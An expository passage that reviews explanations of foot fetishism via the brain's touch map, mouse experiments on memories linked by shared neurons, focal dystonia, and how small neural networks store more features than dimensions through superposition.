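People ranked the body parts in much the same way regardless of their sex, sexual orientation or country. The average ratings of one group accounted for 90% to 98% of the variation in another's. Turnbull and colleagues also found no tendency for people who rated one body part highly to do the same for its neighbours in S1, as they might if erotic feeling spread from patch to patch.

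They also object that S1 seems to be the wrong part of the brain. When surgeons stimulate it, patients feel a neutral tingling, even in the genitals. Kell's toothbrush likewise activated the men's genital patch without producing any sexual feeling. Cazala and colleagues also cite four meta-analyses of brain responses to erotic pictures and films. All four found activity in the secondary somatosensory cortex and the insula, a region that helps to register pleasant touch, but none found it in S1. Some individual studies did link S1 activity to erections, though the brain may simply have been registering the physical change.

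So if a touch on the foot did activate the genital patch, the person might feel a touch on the genitals without finding it erotic. The engineer's experience is compatible with this. He was already having sex, so his arousal could have come from elsewhere in the brain and made a mislocated sensation feel erotic. Turnbull and colleagues suggest that erogenous zones may reflect a map in some region other than S1. Feet and genitals might be neighbours on that map too, but Penfield's map of S1 would not be evidence that they are.

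### Touch and attraction

The survey asked people about touch on their own bodies, whereas a foot fetishist is usually attracted to someone else's feet. A person could find other people's feet exciting and feel nothing special when someone touches their own. Neuroscience News' *We ‘Mirror-Image’ Touch During Sexual Interactions* describes research by Lara Maister and colleagues, who noted that earlier surveys had left out touching a partner and looking at a partner's body.

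Averages can also hide a minority. If 95 people out of 100 rate feet at 1 and the other five rate them at 10, the average is only 1.45. Turnbull's results therefore show that feet are not a common erogenous zone, which is evidence against the claim that the foot and genital areas of the map interfere with each other in everyone. They are much weaker evidence about whether this happens in a few people with unusual wiring.

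But this defence also weakens Ramachandran's explanation. S1 maps a person's own body, so cross-wiring within it should affect how touch on that person's own feet feels. If foot fetishism has nothing to do with such touch, Turnbull's survey cannot refute the explanation, but cross-wiring alone no longer accounts for the fetish either. The explanation would need a further step from feeling one's own feet to desiring someone else's. Maister's work suggests a possible step, which is that people treat a partner's body rather like their own during sex. In that case, foot fetishists should be unusually aroused by touch on their own feet. A survey of foot fetishists could test this, and would be more informative than another survey of students.

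### Neighbours because they were touched together

Ramachandran took the layout of the map as given and asked what it might cause. Farah (1998) tried to explain the layout itself in *Why Does the Somatosensory Homunculus Have Hand Next to Face*. The map has the hand beside the face and the feet beside the genitals, although the body's order would put the hand at the end of the arm and the foot at the end of the leg. Farah's explanation, as The Psychologist (2013) summarises it, combines the curled-up posture of the fetus with the way maps in the brain organise themselves.

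In the womb, the hands often touch the face and the folded legs bring the feet close to the genitals. Each contact sends signals from two body parts at once. Suppose that cells in the young cortex receive weak connections from all over the body, excite their neighbours, and strengthen whichever connections are active when they fire. A cell that responds to the foot will then often fire while signals are arriving from the genitals, and so will its neighbours. After many contacts, the two body parts will activate cells that lie close together. Computer models of self-organising maps have given results consistent with this account.

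On Farah's hypothesis, feet and genitals are related neighbours. They are close on the map because they were active together in the womb, much as "December" and "Christmas" ended up close in Prieto's network. A link between them would then reflect something that happened to the body, even if it served no purpose in adult life. But almost everyone spends time curled up in the womb and few people become foot fetishists, so the hypothesis cannot explain who does. And if the genitals lie between the hip and the knee on the map, they follow the body's order, so their position, which is half of what Farah set out to explain, needs no special explanation.

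### A wrong address

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander proposed a different role for the map in a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The essay compares fetishes with failed generalisation in AI, in which a system learns something that fits its training examples but isn't what its developers wanted. Genes that lead people to have children tend to spread, but they cannot contain a ready-made concept such as "woman", because the brain learns such concepts during childhood. Alexander supposes that the genome instead carries indirect instructions for identifying the right concept once the brain has formed it, and that these sometimes lead to the wrong one.

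For feet, the instruction might include an "address" for the genitals in S1 and a command to feel sexual urges towards whatever is there. If the address is slightly wrong, it points to the feet. This mistake happens during development and doesn't require activity to spread from one patch to the other. The neutral tingling that surgeons produce is therefore a weaker objection to Alexander's version than to Ramachandran's.

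The explanation depends just as much on where the genitals are on the map. Alexander jokes that people were spared a second fetish because the genitals are at the end of the map, with no body part on the other side. If they are between the hip and the knee, they have neighbours on both sides, and a slightly wrong address should often land on the thigh. The address would also point to the person's own feet, so the explanation still doesn't show how touch is linked to attraction.

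Alexander calls these ideas "zero-evidence just-so-story speculations". He suggests that latex appeals to some people because it resembles smooth skin, and that spanking does because it shares its rhythm and strong emotions with sex. In both cases, people would be generalising from one thing to a similar one. Only the foot example depends on where the brain happens to store things, so his explanation of foot fetishism may be wrong even if he is right about fetishes in general.

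Alexander answered several objections from readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Fetishes*. One reader, Erusian, doubted that fetishes are misfires, because display and ritual are a normal part of sex in social species and lingerie appeals to almost everyone. Alexander replied that this doesn't explain people who cannot be aroused unless their partner is dressed entirely in leather. Steve Byrnes suggested that any strong bodily excitement can add to sexual arousal, which would explain spanking without any faulty instruction. Alexander answered that stubbing a toe is also exciting in this sense, yet hardly anyone has a fetish for it. Byrnes's theory would also explain little about foot fetishes, because feet are not especially exciting to begin with.

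Gwern, another reader, suggested that if childhood spanking causes spanking fetishes, they should have become rarer about 20 to 30 years after parents began to spank less. Aella, who runs large surveys on fetishes, found that spanking was more erotic to people whose parents had spanked them, but that spanking fetishists were no older on average than other people. The first result supports a role for experience. The second counts against it, though Alexander noted that fetishes of all kinds may have been less common in the past.

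In the comment most relevant to feet, a reader called Anand described spending weeks trying to get an image generator to draw whole people without cropping them at the knees. Anand tried many descriptions of shoes and socks, came to feel delight whenever feet appeared, and called this "a bit of a foot fetish". The excitement soon wore off when a new version of the software drew feet easily. This is a single, light-hearted anecdote, and the delight may not have been very sexual. But if repeated reward can make feet exciting, a foot fetish could begin with ordinary learning, regardless of where the foot lies on the body map.

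## Can shared or co-active neurons create a false association in the brain?

Experiments in mice are better evidence about causes than studies of amputees, in which researchers can only observe what an injury has done. In mice, researchers can choose which neurons two memories share and then test whether the mice treat those memories as connected. These experiments show that shared neurons can make a mouse fear a sound that never came with a shock. Most of them measure fear by how long a mouse freezes, meaning it stops all movement except breathing.

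### How neurons join a memory

In 1949, the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active together. The simplest version of the Hebbian rule is

$$\Delta w = \eta\, x\, y$$

Here *w* is the strength of the connection, *x* the activity of the sending neuron, *y* the activity of the receiving neuron, and *η* a small number that sets the speed of learning. If either neuron is silent, the connection does not change.

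The rule does not determine which neurons will be active. Many neurons could help store an event, but only some do, and neuroscientists call that group an engram. *The role of neuronal excitability, allocation to an engram and memory linking* (Lau, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) explains that neurons compete to join it. The more excitable neurons, which need less input to fire, tend to win. In the lateral amygdala, a region that mice need for learning to fear a sound, the winners stay more excitable than their neighbours for about six hours, so a similar event during that time tends to recruit many of the same neurons. By the next day they have become less excitable than their neighbours, so a new event recruits others.

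Changes in connection strength, as well as excitability, can influence which neurons store a memory. Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, altered certain connections into the amygdala so that fear training would strengthen them. The neurons they had chosen were then more likely to become part of the fear memory. This advantage disappeared if the researchers weakened the connections again shortly after training.

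### Two boxes and one shock

In *A shared neural ensemble links distinct contextual memories encoded close in time*, Cai, Aharoni and colleagues (2016) let mice explore three boxes that differed in shape, smell and walls. The mice visited box A a week before box C, and box B five hours before box C. A miniature microscope on each mouse's head recorded neurons in CA1, a part of the hippocampus that helps to store memories of places. In eight mice, the neurons active in box C overlapped more with those active in box B than with those active in box A. A second method, which labelled active neurons genetically, showed more overlap than expected by chance when visits were five hours apart, but not when they were seven days apart.

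To test whether the overlap affected behaviour, the researchers let other mice explore the boxes safely and then, two days later, gave them a shock in C. These mice froze about as much in B as in C, although they had never been shocked in B. They froze significantly less in A. In another version, a gap of two days between the boxes produced less overlap and less freezing than a gap of five hours.

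A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that each box activates 100 neurons and that B and C share 20 of them, which gives their activity patterns a cosine similarity of 0.2. The shock strengthens the connection from each of C's neurons to a "fear" neuron by 1. C's neurons now send the fear neuron a total signal of 100, and B's neurons send it 20.

On this account, mice should find B only a fifth as frightening as C, but they froze equally in both. Cai and colleagues suggest that being in B makes a mouse recall C, so the shared neurons bring back the whole memory and not just their share of the fear. Alternatively, freezing may not be proportional to fear, and a modest amount of fear may be enough to make a mouse freeze fully.

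The two memories did not merge. When the researchers put mice back in B every day for five days without a shock, they stayed as afraid of C as mice that had spent the time in an unrelated box. This is compatible with the calculation, because unlearning the 20 shared connections would leave 80 of C's 100 untouched.

Old mice, whose CA1 neurons are less excitable, showed no extra overlap when the visits were five hours apart, and they did not transfer their fear. Cai and colleagues then added an artificial receptor to a scattered group of CA1 neurons in some old mice and gave them a drug that excited those neurons before both visits. These mice froze more in the box where they had not been shocked than old mice that received the drug before the second visit only. This is stronger evidence than the overlap in young mice, because the researchers chose which neurons would be active for both boxes.

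*Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories* (2025) also reports more overlap for boxes visited five hours apart than for boxes visited a week apart, but in a different brain region, a part of the cortex that helps to store memories of places.

### Fear of a harmless sound

Rashid, Josselyn and colleagues studied the competition between neurons more directly. As The Scientist reported in 2016, they taught mice to fear two sounds by pairing each with a shock. The two memories used the same amygdala neurons if the training sessions were 1.5 to six hours apart, and different neurons if they were 18 to 24 hours apart. When the researchers played the second sound without a shock until the mice stopped fearing it, the mice also became less afraid of the first, but only if the two sessions had been within six hours of each other. In Cai's experiment,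 losing the fear of one box had not reduced fear of the other, perhaps because only one box had been paired with a shock.

The researchers could also link two memories formed a day apart by using light to excite the same group of neurons before each lesson. Silencing that group later weakened both fears. Separating memories was much harder. When the researchers silenced the first memory's neurons before a second lesson a few hours later, the mice had trouble forming the second memory at all. This is probably because neurons in a new memory temporarily suppress their competitors, which left no other group available to store the second one.

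Both of Rashid's sounds predicted a shock, so neither fear was false. Lau and colleagues therefore used a harmless second sound. They played mice a tone that ended in a shock, then played the new sound in a different box three or 24 hours later. When the mice heard the second sound again a day later, the three-hour group froze more than the 24-hour group, which froze no more than mice that had never heard the sound before.

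Both groups had frozen equally when they first heard the new sound, so general nervousness doesn't explain the difference. Nor does confusion between similar sounds, since the result was the same when the shock followed a light instead of a tone.

To test what caused the false fear, Lau and colleagues infected a small, random group of amygdala neurons with a virus that let blue light excite them and red light silence them. Blue light just before the shock directed the fear memory to these neurons. Silencing them three hours later, while the new sound played, reduced the false fear. Exciting them 24 hours after the shock, when the false fear would not normally form, produced it.

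The silencing result is hard to interpret because silencing the neurons also weakened the fear of the original tone, so there may have been less fear to transfer to the new sound. The result from exciting the neurons at 24 hours is more convincing because the original fear was unchanged. But exciting the neurons of a fear memory might bring back the fear, and the mouse could then associate the new sound with being afraid through ordinary learning. In either case, the researchers created a fear that nothing in the mouse's surroundings justified.

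The time window for linking memories seems to depend on the procedure. In *Thalamic input to the lateral amygdala determines the temporal window* (2025), a neutral sound and a frightening one became linked when they were 30 minutes apart but not 60. Showing the animals a light between the two sounds prevented the link.

### Silencing the overlap

If shared neurons carry an association, silencing only those neurons should remove it. *Overlapping memory trace indispensable for linking, but not recalling, individual memories* (Yokose, Okubo-Suzuki and colleagues, 2017) tested this with two unrelated bad experiences. Mice first drank water with saccharin, a sweetener, and received an injection that made them ill, so they learned to avoid the taste. A few days later, they learned to associate a tone with a shock. The researchers then played the tone as soon as the mice licked the saccharin, to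 make them recall both experiences at once.

Afterwards, the taste alone made the mice freeze. Of the amygdala neurons active during recall of either memory, 15.2% were active during recall of both. This overlap was 9.1% in mice that had tasted the saccharin again without the tone, and 8.2% in mice that had stayed in their cages.

Yokose and colleagues then labelled the neurons that had been active for both memories and silenced them with light. The mice froze much less after tasting saccharin, though they still avoided it, and the taste made them freeze again when the light was off. Silencing the shared neurons in other mice did not reduce their fear of the tone. In the earlier calculation, silencing the 20 shared neurons would likewise remove B's link to the fear and leave C with 80% of its signal.

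The experiment is good evidence that the shared neurons carried the link, but weaker evidence that the association was false. The tone had accompanied the saccharin and predicted a shock, so freezing at the taste might be a reasonable inference. However, mice froze just as much when the researchers presented the taste and the tone 30 minutes apart. Mice that had never learned to avoid saccharin did not form the link, so pairing the taste with the tone was not enough by itself.

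Weakening one memory could also weaken the other. Shortly after the mice recalled the taste, the researchers injected the amygdala with a drug that blocks the production of new proteins, which can weaken a recently recalled memory. The fear of the tone also became weaker in mice whose two memories were linked, but it persisted in mice without the link.

### When sharing neurons is not enough

Memories can share neurons and remain independent. In *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams* (2018), researchers completely erased one fear memory in mice without affecting another that was linked to it and shared its neurons. Strengthening or weakening the connections specific to one memory changed the recall of that memory only. A neuron has many incoming connections, so it can take part in two memories through different connections. How much learning one thing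 affects the memory of another therefore depends on which connections change, as well as on how many neurons the memories share.

Activating neurons while a memory is being recalled does not always add them to it, either. *Reactivating hippocampal-mediated memories during reconsolidation to disrupt fear* describes an attempt to add other neurons to a fear memory by stimulating them while mice recalled it. When the fear returned later, the stimulated neurons were no more involved than usual. The effect may also depend on the brain region. According to the review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026), Ramirez and colleagues produced false memories by reactivating memory neurons in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, but not in CA1.

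The brain also seems to actively keep some memories apart. *The prefrontal cortex controls memory organization in the hippocampus* (2026) reports the effects of inhibiting part of the prefrontal cortex while mice explored the second of two boxes. When the visits were a week apart, the inhibition increased the overlap in CA1 and led the mice to connect memories they would normally keep separate. It did not change the overlap when the visits were five hours apart. Low excitability alone may therefore not explain why older memories stay separate.

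A link can also form after the second event. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* (2024) reports that memories from different days can become linked when their neurons are active together in the period after learning.

### Do people link memories in the same way?

*Human Memories Can Be Linked by Temporal Proximity* (Yetton, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment on 74 students. The students studied pictures of animals in one session and tools in another, or the reverse, either three hours or seven days apart. The sessions were in different rooms with different experimenters, and the students believed the two studies were unrelated. A day after the second session, the researchers gave the students shocks while they looked at pictures from the first set. The following day, the researchers tested the students' memory and fear of the second set.

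Students in the three-hour group startled more at the second set and had forgotten less of it, but both differences only just reached statistical significance. Their skin responses were no stronger, and the main analysis of heart rate found no difference. A further analysis gave more support to linking. In the three-hour group, students whose skin responded more to the pictures paired with shocks also tended to respond more to the other pictures. When they were tested in a room they had not seen before, the correlation was 0.52, compared with −0.08 in the seven-day group. Heart rate followed a similar pattern, but startle did not.

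Yetton and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. They did not scan anyone's brain, so they cannot show that the two sets of pictures shared neurons. They also point out that a week includes several nights of sleep, which might reset the neurons' excitability. This also applies to the mice, so the crucial difference could be sleep rather than time.

### Joining two fingers

Under the Hebbian rule, if two fingers always feel touch together, a neuron in the S1 body map should also strengthen its connections from both. Suppose a neuron has a connection of strength 1 from the middle finger and one of strength 0.2 from the ring finger, and *η* is 0.1. A touch on the middle finger alone produces activity of 1, so the middle-finger connection grows by 0.1 and the ring-finger connection stays the same. A touch on both fingers produces activity of 1.2, so each connection grows by 0.12.

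After ten joint touches, the connection strengths are about 4.1 for the middle finger and 3.3 for the ring finger. The ring finger now drives the neuron about four-fifths as strongly as the middle finger, up from a fifth. Real connections cannot keep growing like this, so more realistic models limit the growth.

In 1988, Clark and colleagues surgically joined the skin of neighbouring fingers in adult owl monkeys, so that the two fingers were touched at the same time much more often. The boundary between the fingers on the brain's touch map disappeared. This fits the prediction, but the change in the map does not show whether the monkeys could still feel which finger had been touched.

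Touching different points on the skin at the same time can even be useful. *Sensory Abnormalities in Focal Hand Dystonia and Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* describes how a few hours of paired touch in rats reversibly enlarged the area of the brain's touch map that represents the stimulated skin. A similar procedure made people better at telling nearby points on the skin apart, so a larger shared response doesn't necessarily cause confusion.

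### Focal dystonia

Focal hand dystonia makes the fingers curl or tense against a person's will, often during one particular task such as playing the piano. Here the unwanted association is between movements, because trying to move one finger also moves another. In 1996, Byl and colleagues found that when monkeys trained intensively on a repetitive hand task for 12 to 25 weeks, the brain's map of the hand became distorted and the monkeys lost control of their movements. According to *Musician's dystonia* (2025), monkeys that used a less repetitive strategy kept both their maps and their control. This suggests that the kind of practice mattered.

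*Proprioceptive Dysfunction in Focal Dystonia* reports that people with dystonia also have unusual finger maps, with the fingers closer together than on other people's maps and in the wrong order. In one group of patients, the maps were more orderly after treatment that included retraining the fingers, and the change was related to how much their movements improved.

But in patients with only one affected hand, the map of the *healthy* hand was even more abnormal. If repetitive use had merged the fingers in the brain's map, the affected hand should have the worse map. The abnormality may instead have preceded the symptoms and made some people more vulnerable to them. *Flexibility of movement organization in piano performance* reports that about 1–2% of pianists develop dystonia, so years of moving the fingers in quick succession are not enough to cause it.

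Lu and Pena (2026), in *Focal Task-Specific Dystonia*, propose that dystonia begins in the motor cortex rather than the touch map. They suggest that neurons that work together on a practised movement excite one another too strongly for inhibition to control. Their evidence comes partly from a computer model that can produce the same behaviour with other settings, so the hypothesis still needs testing. If it is right, Byl's distorted touch maps could be a result of abnormal movement as much as a cause.

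### Timing, distance and learning

The joined-finger experiment separates the effect of timing from that of distance. The fingers' patches of cortex were already side by side before the operation, with a clear boundary between them. The boundary disappeared after the surgery made the fingers feel touch together more often. In the hippocampus, the neurons for one box are scattered among those for others, so the distance between groups of neurons cannot explain why fear spread from box C to box B.

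Overlap alone did not make Cai's mice afraid. Their memories of B and C had already overlapped for two days before the shock, but they had no fear to spread between those memories until they were shocked. An amputation silences one input without pairing it with another, so it does not necessarily lead to the same kind of learning.

Most of these overlaps were not entirely accidental, because the two events had occurred close together in time. A mouse that is hurt soon after visiting a place may have good reason to be wary of it. The best evidence about accidental overlaps comes from the experiments in which researchers used light or a drug to choose the shared neurons. Those experiments show that an arbitrary overlap can create a false association, but only with artificial stimulation that a mouse would never normally experience.

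## Why do networks store more features than they have room for?

In the mouse experiments, researchers had to choose the shared neurons themselves to create an overlap with no basis in experience. Artificial networks produce such overlaps in ordinary training, mainly because most features are absent from most inputs. Few sentences mention Martin Luther King, for example, so a direction reserved for that feature would almost always be unused. If two rare features share space, they interfere only occasionally, and the network can store both.

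### A layer that is too narrow

Elhage and colleagues tested this idea on networks small enough to inspect completely. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so they invented the features themselves. Each input is a list of numbers, one for each feature. A feature has the value 0 with probability *S* (its sparsity) and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. If *S* is 0.99, each feature is active in one input out of 100 on average.

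The network has to squeeze this list through a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than there are features, then rebuild it. It adds up the feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, then reads each feature back along its direction with a bias and a ReLU:

$$h = \sum_i x_i W_i, \qquad x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

Here *x* is the true value of a feature, *x′* the rebuilt value, *W* the direction and *b* the bias. Training adjusts the directions and biases to reduce the loss, which adds up the squared errors over all inputs:

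$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The importance *I* determines how much an error on each feature adds to the loss. The loss doesn't penalize overlap itself, so overlap increases the loss only when it causes errors.

In one experiment, a network had to pass 20 features through five dimensions, and each feature was 70% as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important at right angles and did not store the other 15. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network stored more of them. The less important features started sharing space first, and the most important ones did so later. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five features, however rare they were.

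### Benefit and interference

For the version without a ReLU, the loss splits roughly into two parts:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

The first part measures the benefit lost when a feature is not fully represented. It is zero if the feature's direction has length 1, and equals the feature's full importance if the length is 0, which means the network has dropped the feature. The second part is the penalty for interference, and every pair of directions adds to it unless the two are at right angles. In this version, the benefit of an extra feature never outweighs the interference it brings.

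The ReLU changes the second part. When only one feature is active, at strength 1, the loss becomes

$$L_1 = \sum_i I_i\,\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j + b_j)^2$$

With no bias, negative overlap (between directions more than 90 degrees apart) now causes no error until both features are active at once, as in the triangle described earlier. This seldom happens when each feature is rarely active. If each of 20 features is active half the time, almost every input contains at least two. If each is active 1% of the time, about 17% of inputs contain exactly one and only 1.7% contain more.

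Training favours negative overlaps, so accidental neighbours in these small networks are more likely to hide each other than to evoke each other. But some positive overlap remains when features are very rare and the network packs them tightly. For instance, the directions of five equally important features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon. Each feature has two neighbours 72 degrees away, with a cosine of 0.31, and two 144 degrees away, with a cosine of −0.81. The network used negative biases to limit false readings from the nearer pair.

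### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case, in which two equally important features have to fit into one dimension. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability *p* and off (0) otherwise. The network can store only the first, which gives an error of 1 whenever the second is on and an average loss of *p*.

The network can also store the two features in opposite directions, as +1 and −1. It then reads both correctly unless they are on together, when they cancel out and both seem absent. The average loss is therefore 2*p*².

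A third option is to store both features in the same direction, each with length 1/√2. Both readings then equal the average of the two features. If only one feature is on, both readings are 0.5. The average loss is *p*(1 − *p*).

The table shows the total loss over 10,000 inputs.

| How often each feature is on | Drop one | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of inputs | 6,000 | 7,200 | 2,400 |
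| 1% of inputs | 100 | 2 | 99 |

When each feature is on in 60% of inputs, opposite directions are the worst choice because the features are on together in more than a third of inputs. At 1%, they are on together in one input out of 10,000, and sharing causes a fiftieth as much error as dropping a feature. Making the features 60 times rarer therefore reduces the error from sharing 3,600-fold, but the error from dropping one only 60-fold.

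The third option most resembles a false association, because either feature makes the other look half present even though nothing in the data connects them. Tom McGrath described this "confused feature" solution in a comment published with Elhage's paper. Shi and colleagues explain that it can appear when both features are important and common and the network has no biases. A network with biases could do equally well in this example by dropping one feature and always outputting its average value. For rare features, confusing the two has almost no benefit, so limited space alone is unlikely to produce this solution.

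Importance also affects whether sharing is worthwhile. If the second feature matters only a tenth as much as the first, dropping it gives a loss of 0.1*p*, while storing the two in opposite directions gives a loss of 1.1*p*². Sharing is therefore better only if each feature is on in fewer than about 9% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of importance and sparsity, across a wide range of both. The second feature switched abruptly between being absent, sharing the dimension and having it to itself.

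When features vary in strength, the errors can be more misleading than two features vanishing. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two features, with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, point in opposite directions. They sum to 0.2 in the first feature's direction, so the first is read as 0.2 and the second as 0. A third feature has a dimension to itself, so its strength of 0.5 is read correctly, and the weakest of the three features now looks like the strongest.

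### How a network divides its space

To describe how much room each feature gets, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define its capacity as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum in the denominator includes the feature itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a dropped feature has a capacity of 0. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions have 1/2 each, because the denominator is twice the numerator. Each feature in an evenly spaced triangle has 2/3, and each in a pentagon has 2/5. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions, and these arrangements reach that limit. For example, three times 2/3 and five times 2/5 both equal 2. The two features 60 degrees apart in the first section have only 0.8 each, which leaves 0.4 of their two dimensions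 unused.

A feature's capacity depends on its squared overlaps with other features, so a cosine of +0.5 reduces it as much as one of −0.5. Capacity therefore measures how crowded a feature is, but not whether its neighbours will activate or suppress it.

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a limited total that a network divides among features. Suppose a little more capacity would reduce the loss by 3 units if it went to feature A, but only by 2 if it went to feature B. Moving some from B to A then lowers the total loss. If each addition to a feature's capacity helps less than the last, moving more brings the two benefits closer together, and the best allocation makes them equal. But a feature's capacity cannot go above 1 or below 0. A very important feature may reach 1 while its benefit is still higher than the others', and a very unimportant one may get none because even a little capacity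 would reduce the loss more elsewhere.

They solve this exactly for a network whose task is to add up the squares of its features, each multiplied by its importance *v*. If the result lies between 0 and 1, the best capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\,\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

and otherwise it is whichever limit is nearer. The number *k* is the kurtosis, which is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. The number *λ* acts as a price for capacity, set so that the features together use all the available dimensions.

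Suppose four features with importances of 1.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.15 have to share two dimensions, and *k* is 11. If the features' strengths are spread evenly around zero when they are active, a *k* of 11 means they are active about 16% of the time. The features then get capacities of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The return on further capacity is 2 for each of the two middle features. It is 2.88 for the first, but that feature already has a whole dimension. It is only 1.13 for the last, so the network drops that feature.

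Sharing is worthwhile for these features only if *k* is above 3, which means they are active less than 60% of the time. If they are active more often, each extra unit of capacity is worth at least as much as the last, so the best policy is to store the most important features fully and ignore the rest.

This network's loss also has a benefit part and an interference part, which Scherlis and colleagues call "hallucinated correlations". The correct answer depends on each feature separately, but when two features' directions overlap, the network's answer also depends on their combination, even though the combination has no significance in the data. As features become rarer, these errors matter less relative to the benefit of storing more features.

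The two toy models differ in how many others a feature can interfere with. Elhage's networks often split their features into small groups at right angles to one another, so each feature interferes with only a few others. In Scherlis's model, all the features that share space belong to one large group, so each can interfere with many more. This difference comes from the design of the networks and their tasks, so either pattern may not hold in a language model.

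How often one feature appears can also change the overlaps between others. Elhage and colleagues started with the pentagon, in which each feature was active 5% of the time, and changed how often one of them was active. When that feature became more common, the other directions moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved closer, and when it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two pairs of opposite directions.

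### Sharing by chance

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* also explains how random initial weights can lead unrelated features to share a neuron even when there is plenty of room. Each feature starts with a slightly stronger connection to one neuron than to the others. If training also penalises the total size of the activations, the penalty weakens every connection by the same amount, while the benefit of storing the feature strengthens each connection in proportion to its size. Strong connections grow and weak ones disappear until each feature usually has one neuron left, which may also be the neuron left to another feature. Noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

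Sometimes two features start out with their strongest connections to the same neuron. If those connections have the same sign, each feature causes a false reading of the other, and training pushes one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the false readings, so both features stay on the neuron.

We can estimate how many neurons are shared in this way. *n* features form about *n*²/2 pairs. In a layer of *d* neurons, each pair has a 1/*d* chance of starting out strongest on the same neuron, and half of the pairs that do will have opposite signs, which gives about *n*²/(4*d*) shared neurons. For 256 features, this is 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and four in a layer of 4,096, which has 16 neurons for every feature. Experiments with networks of these sizes gave numbers close to the estimates.

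However, the inputs in those experiments contained only one feature at a time. If two features on the same neuron were sometimes active together, they would partly cancel, which would create pressure during training to separate them. In real data, unrelated features seldom occur together, so this pressure may be weak.

If features share neurons because the network is short of space, adding enough neurons should remove the need for sharing. Adding neurons also makes sharing less common if chance causes it, but may not eliminate it. Shi and colleagues point out that finding a polysemantic neuron is not enough to tell the two causes apart.

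### How close are unrelated features?

To judge whether two features in a real model are unusually close, we need to know how close they would be by chance. Suppose that two directions of length 1 are random in a space of *d* dimensions. We can choose the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis, and the cosine between the two is then the second direction's first coordinate. The squares of its *d* coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/*d* on average, and the typical cosine is

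$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

or the same size with a minus sign. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, this is 1/48, or about 0.02. A feature at strength 1 would then typically change the reading of an unrelated feature by about 0.02. These small changes can add up: if 100 unrelated features are active at strength 1, their combined effect is typically about 0.2.

The closest pairs in a large collection will overlap much more than the typical pair. Among 16,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, about 200 of the 128 million pairs should have a cosine above 0.1 or below -0.1. A cosine of 0.3 would be almost impossible by chance, so two features that close must be close for some other reason, such as a shared meaning or the way training packed them together.

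The rule assumes that directions are spread evenly over all the dimensions. If they occupied only 100 of the 2,304, the typical cosine would be 0.1. Training can also place unrelated features much further from right angles than chance would, as it does with pairs that point in opposite directions.

On average, however, even the best arrangement cannot do much better than random directions when features greatly outnumber dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, the mean squared overlap between *n* directions of length 1 is at least

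$$\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}$$

For the 16,000 features above, the square root of this is 0.019, compared with 0.021 for random directions. So training can't reduce the average squared overlap much, but it can change which features overlap and whether the overlap is positive or negative.

### Do wider networks have less interference?

The typical overlap falls slowly as a layer gets wider. Doubling the width halves the squared overlap, which reduces the overlap itself by about 30%. Cutting the overlap from 0.02 to 0.01 would take four times as many dimensions.

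In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined how this sharing affects a network's performance. They used a version of Elhage's model in which some features were much more common than others, and controlled the amount of sharing with a training setting that shrinks or lengthens the vectors representing the features. With little sharing, the network stored only the most common features, and most of the loss came from those it had dropped. With heavy sharing, it stored all of them, and most of the loss came from overlap. Under heavy sharing, the loss fell in proportion to 1/*d* for a wide range of feature frequencies, as expected if it depended on the squared overlaps.

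The most common features had longer vectors and squared overlaps close to the theoretical minimum, while rarer features overlapped more on average. If language models behave the same way, rare concepts are the most exposed to accidental interference.

Liu and colleagues then studied four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. The final layer of each model has one direction for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model can produce. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/*d*, where *d* is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell in inverse proportion to width to the power 0.91, close to the predicted power of 1.

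The match is encouraging, but random directions would also have squared overlaps of 1/*d*, so it does not show that training arranged the tokens carefully. The measurement covers only tokens in the final layer, and features such as "insecure code" may behave differently in the middle of a model. Wider models also tend to be deeper, and Liu and colleagues accept that the extra layers may explain part of the improvement in loss.

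An average also cannot rule out strong interference between particular features. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has more than a billion pairs, and the average would hardly change if the two representations in a few thousand of those pairs were almost identical. A wider model may therefore have less interference between most features while some pairs remain just as close.

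## What decides which features end up close together?

In most of the toy experiments, researchers switched each invented feature on and off independently, so no pair was more closely related than any other. Real features tend to occur in groups, as "December" and "Christmas" do, and a network may therefore put their directions close together.

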